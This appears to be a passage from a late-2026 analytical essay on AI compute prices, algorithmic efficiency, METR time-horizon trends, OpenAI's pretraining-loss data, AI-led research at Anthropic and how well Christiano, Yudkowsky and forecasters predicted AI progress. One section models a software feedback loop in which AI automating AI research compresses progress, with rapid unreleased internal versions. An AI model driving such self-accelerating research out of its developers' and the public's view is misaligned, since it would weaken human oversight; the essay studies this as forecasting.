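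That last customer may have much less valuable work to offer than the first. Ten million extra software engineers would presumably run out of $250,000 tasks. Patel wasn't sure they would. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because new workers also bring specialisation and new ideas. Readers answered that immigrants arrive over years and spend their wages, whereas AI workers can multiply at once and aren't consumers. Patel had already conceded that the change might be too big and too fast for the immigration finding to apply. In the near term, though, each copy of an AI engineer needs a chip to run on, so the extra workers can't all arrive at once as long as compute only triples each year.

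Another reader pointed out that an American engineer's salary partly reflects living costs and immigration limits, which don't apply to a chip. A third thought that $250,000 might hold only for the first jobs AI takes over, and could then fall to $50,000. But $50,000 a year is $5.70 an hour, more than twice the H100 contract rate of April 2026. So even a fairly pessimistic salary estimate implies a large rise in chip rents, if AI engineers of human ability can run on single chips.

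Bitcoin mining shows how competition can reduce what a machine earns. Miners share a fixed reward plus fees, so each new machine leaves less for the others, until mining barely covers the cost of electricity and equipment. When the machines were scarce, their makers took some of the profit. AI differs in having no fixed total reward to divide. The reader who offered the comparison thought it strengthened the supply half of Patel's argument.

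In 2026, scarcity sharply raised memory prices and the cost of renting chips, but SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had hardly used their power to raise prices. Nvidia's prices therefore reflected little of the shortage.

### Substitutes and bottlenecks

Patel raised the best-known precedent against his forecast. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would get more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and lost. High prices had encouraged people to find more metal and to use less of it. But Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, and Patel thinks the supply of compute responds to high prices much more slowly than mining does.

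RCR Wireless (2026) describes the usual cycle in computing, in which money goes to whatever part is scarce until supply catches up and another part becomes the limit. If AI hardware follows this pattern, compute may remain scarce after a chip shortage ends because memory or electricity runs short instead.

A high enough price can also pay for very hasty expansion. Shulman noted that TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. TSMC would have to more than double its prices to recover the cost of all that equipment from one year's sales. This would normally be absurd, but customers could afford it if each chip did the work of a well-paid engineer. Chips that valuable would lead companies to build more factories, although this would take years. Patel also expects compute to become cheap eventually, once robots can turn sand and copper into computers,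 so the disagreement is mostly about how long compute will stay scarce.

Software suits his argument unusually well because an AI can write and test a program entirely on a computer. In drug development, AI may design a molecule in hours, but researchers still have to test it in people and wait for the results. Faster design is therefore worth much less than the salaries of the chemists it replaces would suggest. How much a laboratory would pay to rent chips depends on how many more drugs it can sell, and trials may limit that number.

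Anyone can download and run a free model, but they still have to pay for the chips it runs on. Suppose a leading model finishes a task in one chip-hour and its developer charges $6 on top, while a free model takes three chip-hours. If chips cost $2 an hour, the leading model costs $8 and the free one $6, but at $20 an hour they cost $26 and $60. Patel argues that expensive compute would favour the best models in this way and let their developers charge more. Readers disagreed about whether the leading models are more efficient. One thought that ten copies of a cheaper model might often be better value, and another replied that on some tasks a thousand copies would still fail.

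### More capability from each chip

Better algorithms make chip prices harder to interpret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. They first used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that it scores higher the further its capability exceeds that difficulty.

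They then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Within each family of Meta's LLaMA models, members differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Across leading models, the part of capability not explained by compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168) = 5.9, or about six, would produce the same gain.

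The estimate is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families give central values of 4, 5 and 20, and the plausible range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Using the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gives about ninefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of threefold, and puts the yearly improvement in computation per dollar at only about 1.3-fold.

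*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, a fixed budget would go nearly eight times as far each year, and an observer who watched only hardware would miss most of the change.

Rising rents don't necessarily make it more expensive to train a given model. H100 rents rose nearly 60 percent in the year to autumn 2026, but if training a model takes a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier, it still costs about 73 percent less. Falling rents don't show that progress has slowed, either. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that capability would keep rising at more than half its recent pace even if nobody used more compute for training.

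Patel expected some current uses of AI, such as making short videos, to become unaffordable as compute got more expensive. Several readers thought he had overlooked efficiency, and they are probably right. Suppose the price of compute rises to 15 times its current level in two years, while the compute needed to make a video of the same quality falls to a sixth each year, or a thirty-sixth over the two years. The video would then cost less than half what it does now. The sixfold estimate is for training, so applying it to running models is a guess, but *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling even faster, by a factor of ten a year.

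### Frontier models on modest hardware

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took little compute to train (fewer than 10^26 operations).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $170 million at the April contract rate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the run in a month. JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship about 16 million AI chips in 2026, so a developer could train a leading model without visibly affecting the chip market.

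backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure in Kaplan's statement includes the later stages of training as well as the first. But the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The figure also seems to leave out the many experiments that come before a final run and the cost of serving customers afterwards.

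Laws that use compute as a warning sign face the same problem. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some quite capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of that size would cost only about $17 million. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

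### Whether efficiency reduces the demand for chips

Cheap training runs like DeepSeek's could reduce or increase the number of chips developers need, depending on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose customers buy 100 jobs a day and each takes two chip-hours, so they need 200 chip-hours. A better method halves both the compute and the price per job. If customers now buy 150 jobs, they need only 150 chip-hours and chip rents should fall, but if they buy 300, they need 300 chip-hours and rents should rise.

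The price of ordinary computing has tended to fall as its quantity grew. Shulman estimates that each doubling of the world's compute has brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. That is a rise of about 15 percent, so revenue per unit of compute fell by more than 40 percent. He expects the fraction to rise from one-fifth to one or more as computers become able to do more kinds of work. At one, revenue per unit of compute stays flat, and above one it rises. Patel's figures for Anthropic, tenfold revenue on threefold compute, amount to about two doublings of revenue for each doubling of compute. That is about ten times Shulman's one-fifth, though one fast-growing company can't represent a whole industry.

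Efficiency can also make a customer spend more by making a new kind of work practical. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how its author was paying $200 a month each to Anthropic and OpenAI, and expected that a year later the same capabilities would cost $20. He still expected his total spending to rise, because he would want whatever was newest by then. Coding agents had a similar effect on a larger scale, since an engineer who runs several can use more computation in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year.

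Some efficient methods work best for developers that already have many chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Such a technique gives developers with large clusters more reason to expand them but does little for developers with few chips.

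Evidence from 2026 suggests that greater efficiency raised overall demand for computing, or at least didn't reduce it enough to stop chip rents from rising. This may change if models become good enough for most jobs and customers stop paying extra for better ones, because further efficiency would then mostly free up chips. A sudden large gain in efficiency could also free up chips before customers found new uses for them, which is the "hardware overhang" discussed in earlier debates.

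### When prices should rise

The rent for an unchanged chip should rise when all of these conditions hold:

- New uses of AI add more to the demand for compute than better algorithms save.
- Manufacturers, data centres and electricity suppliers can't expand as fast as that demand.
- Customers have no cheaper alternative, such as a smaller model or a human worker.
- Chip owners are free to raise their rates, because contracts are ending or new customers are waiting.

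More useful AI directly helps with only the first and third. Without the second, rental prices can fall even as AI gets more useful, as they did in 2023 and 2024.

Patel's supply figures also imply a test for 2028. If nearly all the advanced chip production available for AI is being used for it by then, compute should grow only about 1.7-fold a year. The price per computation, and the H100's rent, should then rise if total spending on compute grows by more than about 70 percent a year, and fall if it grows by less. A fall could mean that customers were disappointed with AI or that serving them took far fewer chips. Sales figures would help distinguish these explanations, as would data on how developers divide their compute, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun to publish for one company.

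## Whether progress stayed gradual in 2025 and 2026

AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026, but on most measures each leading model was at most a few months ahead of the recent trend. The sharpest change appears in data that OpenAI published in November 2026, and researchers disagree about its cause. AI's effect on the wider economy was still small.

### Longer tasks

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with 50 percent reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every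 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original doubling time of seven months means about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The table starts from GPT-5 and compares later models with both trends, counting a work week as 40 hours.

| Model and release date | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
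|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About a work week | 8 hours | 31 hours |

The last measurement comes from METR's November update, which Faisal (2026) cites from The Information's account in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. GPT-6 Astra was about 16 months ahead of the old trend but only about a month ahead of the new one. The new trend was fitted to models released before 2026, so GPT-6 Astra was a fair test of it. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, which suggests the pace changed once, around 2024, and then held.

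Even a forecaster who knew about the faster pace guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be no more than about 40. That March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this prediction was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours more than three months before the end of the year.

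The individual horizons are very uncertain. Opus 4.6's could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had guessed the human times for many of them. METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

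Ũultiplying task length by the same factor may also not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress would seem to speed up as models passed through the easier range. This might explain part of the acceleration in 2024, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

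METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that required more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can choose what to work on.

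### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. He wanted developers to use the measure in shared safety standards, and accepted that publishing it would help competitors.

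overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50 percent.

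METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, joined at the date that fit best. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The analysis left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend put the new pace at four to ten times the old one.

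Over the nine months from February to November, the new pace lowers the loss by about 0.117. At the old pace this would have taken 5.3 years, so OpenAI ended up about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. Nine months of progress would equal 3 years of the old trend at the lowest estimate of the speed-up and 7.5 years at the highest.

The old trend is a poor basis for comparison, however, because progress before 2026 was so uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted line's rate, though the two models came out only months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. At that rate, the nine months contained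 about two years of progress instead of five.

The long flat stretch may explain the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all the delayed improvements and use computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining. This would be a small hardware overhang inside one company. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration was less clear because its loss had kept falling in the years before. That fits gw's explanation, although the two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

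Mowshowitz also mentions two possible faults in the data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for this. That change came in 2024, however, so it would not by itself explain a break in 2026. The test sample was also small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Why other measures show no such break

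Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If models suddenly became several years better at prediction, we might expect their other abilities to improve by as much.

This is probably because loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly improved the models but barely changed their loss. Models that use more written reasoning can also do better on tests without predicting text any better. The loss graph therefore understates OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025,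 and some of the company's apparent acceleration in 2026 is a return to the kind of progress that lowers loss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much improvement a model's loss fails to capture. Among freely downloadable reasoning models with equal loss, capability scores still rose about 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as among the best such models overall. It is unclear whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

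Epoch AI's scores rose in small steps between April 2025 and March 2026. The record went from 147.1 to 158.6, a rate of about 13 points a year. The largest rise from one record holder to the next was 2.8 points, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, equal to about two and a half months of progress at that rate. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so some of the steps may be noise, but a jump equal to several years of progress would have stood out.

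### A steeper slope or a jump

A jump raises a measure once, and the measure then grows at its old pace. With a steeper slope, the gap from the old trend keeps widening. In this invented example, a score has been rising by 10 points a year.

| | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Jump of 10 points | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Slope doubles | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

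After one year, the jump and the steeper slope have both put the score exactly one year ahead, so someone who tested only one model then could not tell them apart. After two years, the jump still puts the score one year ahead, while the steeper slope puts it two years ahead.

OpenAI's loss looks more like a steeper slope, because it fell over a series of models starting with GPT-5.3. If it kept falling at the same pace, it would be ten years ahead of the fitted trend by about October 2027. That lead would be as large as a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' study of past technologies, but it would not count as one because no single step would have produced it.

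Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is harder to classify. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal tests. The score rose by about 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the earlier trend. The slope became 1.86 times as steep if it changed at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as steep if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. An estimate this sensitive to the starting point can't be very reliable. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from that spring, reasonably concluded that it was too early to tell.

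Newer Anthropic models, which METR added to its graph in November, helped settle the matter. METR's analysis rejected a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Either way, Anthropic's progress seems to have become permanently faster, though by less than the most dramatic estimate from April.

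The field may have sped up only once. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress followed a single straight line on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's index roughly doubled about a year later, and Anthropic then took the lead. If each company doubled its pace once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, progress at the frontier would be twice as fast as before 2024, not four times as fast. This is a simpler explanation than AI speeding up its own development, though both could be true.

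### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic has published the most about how much of its work AI does. Its October securities filing said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

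Writing code is only part of research, because somebody still has to decide what to build and whether the result means anything. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and a model may overrate what other copies of it have done, so the 26 percent figure is doubtful. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a rater that overrated the work equally in both months would still have found a large increase.

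Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate from the amount of code how much more each researcher was producing. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, rising with the square root of each, eight times the code alone would raise output by a factor of 2.8. Kwa tried several standard economic models and got more than a doubling from all of them, but these results depend on a line of code being worth as much as before. If three-quarters of the new code were padding, the factor in the example would be only 1.4. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The multiple also jumped from 8 to 45 in one quarter, which is another reason to doubt that lines of code measure research, even allowing for the different baselines.

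METR also examined Anthropic from inside and found, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be making the company's AI progress about twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on this estimate. METR had been more critical in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

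If Claude instantly finished the 26 percent of the work that it leads and helped with nothing else, research would go 35 percent faster. The rest of a twofold speed-up would have to come from people working faster with Claude's help.

The timing also makes it less likely that AI-led research started the acceleration. Anthropic's index began to rise faster between November 2025 and April 2026, but Claude was leading less than 1 percent of the research in February. AI help with coding could have contributed by then. The feedback loop in Davidson's model, where AI takes over a growing share of AI research, is more likely to explain progress after August 2026 than before it.

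### Revenue, investment and output

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). This twelvefold growth is close to the company's earlier trend of tenfold a year. But quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third.

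By late 2026, spending on AI had passed $100 billion a year but had not reached the trillions that Christiano expected. At an assumed average of $20,000 to $40,000 each, the 16.3 million AI chips in JPMorgan's estimate for 2026 would cost about $330 billion to $650 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Anthropic alone disclosed commitments to spend about $895 billion over several years. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

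The United States economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the government's upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by AI. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, even if nobody uses it. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is helping people work, and its growth was not unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

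We would expect these statistics from a small but fast-growing sector. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of world output. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, but even five times that revenue would be hard to detect in the growth figures.

### Scoring the old predictions

Christiano and Yudkowsky's predictions from 2021 can now be compared with events, along with one pair of odds that Christiano recorded early in 2022.

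| Prediction | Position in December 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: spending reaches trillions before AI transforms the world | Hundreds of billions a year and still rising | Christiano, so far |
| Christiano: the strongest AI comes from the most heavily funded line of research | Large language models from a few very rich companies lead | Christiano |
| Christiano: Codex earns at most $320 million in its sixth year | Coding agents helped bring Anthropic's sales to a rate of $68 billion a year | Not Christiano |
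| Yudkowsky: a big leap in AI income would come in a lightly regulated business such as programming | Programming produced one | Yudkowsky |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: Christiano 8 percent, Yudkowsky at least 16 percent | Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 | Yudkowsky |
| Christiano: Nvidia's markup shrinks | It grew | Not Christiano |
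| Christiano: world output grows 10 percent in a year before any catastrophe | Not yet | Undecided |
| Christiano: output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | It has done neither | Undecided |

Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65 percent in the year to January 2022 to 75 percent in the year to January 2025, according to its annual accounts. It went from charging about 2.9 times the direct cost of its products to charging 4 times.

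Christiano was right about the general direction but too cautious about the speed. His programming forecast was too low by a factor of about 200 if we compare it with all of Anthropic's revenue, but that comparison is unfair to him because Codex was a single early product. The Olympiad result is a better test, and it should make us trust Yudkowsky's sense of how quickly abilities arrive somewhat more. It is only modest evidence because both men thought the result unlikely, with Christiano giving it 8 percent and Yudkowsky 16 percent.

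AI revenue is stronger evidence against a fast takeoff. By Christiano's method of updating on revenue, $68 billion a year lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from about 33 percent to about 15 percent. The critic who rejected this method said that his view implied nothing about sales before a takeoff. Yudkowsky can't make that argument if spending reaches trillions of dollars, because he said in 2021 that his model almost ruled out spending on that scale.

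Someone who favours the gradual view can also point out that coding assistants earned money before AI led any research, that each model followed a slightly weaker one already on sale, and that several companies stayed close together in the lead. None of this fits a scenario in which a strange prototype appears without precursors.

Yet the same record supports Yudkowsky in one important way: AI became extraordinary in some fields while the economy barely changed. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in a year when American productivity grew by 2.1 percent. Yudkowsky had expected growth to stay near 5 percent until the end. If AI keeps improving much faster than businesses adopt it, Christiano's four-year test could fail even without a sudden jump in AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky also responded to OpenAI's loss data by remarking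 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, a smooth curve gives little warning of what the next model will be able to do.

The test could still show either a gradual or a fast takeoff. An economy growing 4.3 percent a year takes more than 16 years to double. In the simple model where AI output adds to human output, the takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. Anthropic grew 47 percent in its slowest recent quarter, which would be 4.7-fold growth if sustained for a year. If the whole AI sector grew at that rate until it dominated the economy, Christiano would lose. But Anthropic has been taking customers from rivals, and its growth rate would have to continue for years in a sector many times larger.

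### A feedback loop in software

Steady progress up to December 2026 does not rule out a sharp acceleration later. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. This could happen without new chips, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. Starting from 12 months, the doublings then take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, which adds up to about 33 months, and the next six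 take about 12 months altogether. If each doubling needs twice as much work, every doubling takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing.

The argument therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on whether AI can do all the research. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips could slow the experiments no matter how many AI researchers there were. METR's judgment tasks are another reason for doubt, since a system that cannot design a useful test may not be able to direct a research programme. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is valuable.

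On the other hand, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took relatively little compute to train, which suggests that much of the recent progress already came from better methods. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as happened in mathematics. METR also warned in its May review that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, a possibility that Anthropic had missed in its risk report.

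A loop of this kind would still pass through every intermediate level of ability. But if a new version replaced the last one every few weeks, the company might never put most of them on sale, and its customers would see a jump.

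## Who was surprised, and by what

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 surprised many people who tracked it for a living. They forecast 2025 test scores fairly well but greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. In November 2026, some of the forecasters who had expected the fastest progress concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research, much sooner than they had predicted.

### Forecasts made years ahead

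In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

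| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were the most surprised. Christiano gave the olympiad result an 8 percent chance, about the same as the experts did. Yudkowsky came closest, giving it at least 16 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

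Across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so this doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

AI researchers changed their minds abruptly after ChatGPT. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, a few months before ChatGPT's release. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. The date had moved by one year in six years, and then by 13 years in little more than one. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists an even earlier date, 2033, from the forecasting site Metaculus in February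 2026, but warns that forecasters define AGI differently. (It also gives the researchers' date as 2040, which is not the published median for this question.)

Some older forecasts were too cautious about AI because they underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. In the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quoted a review of forecasts that had been nearly right about spending and hardware costs but had assumed algorithmic progress of 30 percent a year, when it was closer to 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30 percent a year and 243 times as efficient at 200 percent.

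One of the best long-range forecasts was "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Kokotajlo's forecast became famous partly because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence that others could have done the same.

### Forecasts made one year ahead

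Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, about what would happen in 2025. Nearly three-quarters had worked on AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
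|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
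| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The revenue forecast was only about half of actual revenue, partly because the survey gave forecasters an out-of-date revenue figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so with the correct figure they might have predicted up to $19.2 billion, which would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

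They made the opposite mistake about public concern, expecting it to rise about nine times as much as it did. These people followed AI closely and expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so inattention can't explain either error. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on the effects of AI than on test scores. A forecaster can extrapolate test scores without knowing what score a product needs before it is worth buying.

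The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has a longer record of year-ahead predictions. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct and another 13 as partly correct. This record is hard to judge because the share of correct predictions depends on how bold they were.

### AI 2027 and its authors' changes of mind

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario contained enough numbers for them to grade it themselves, which they did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

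| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5 percent |
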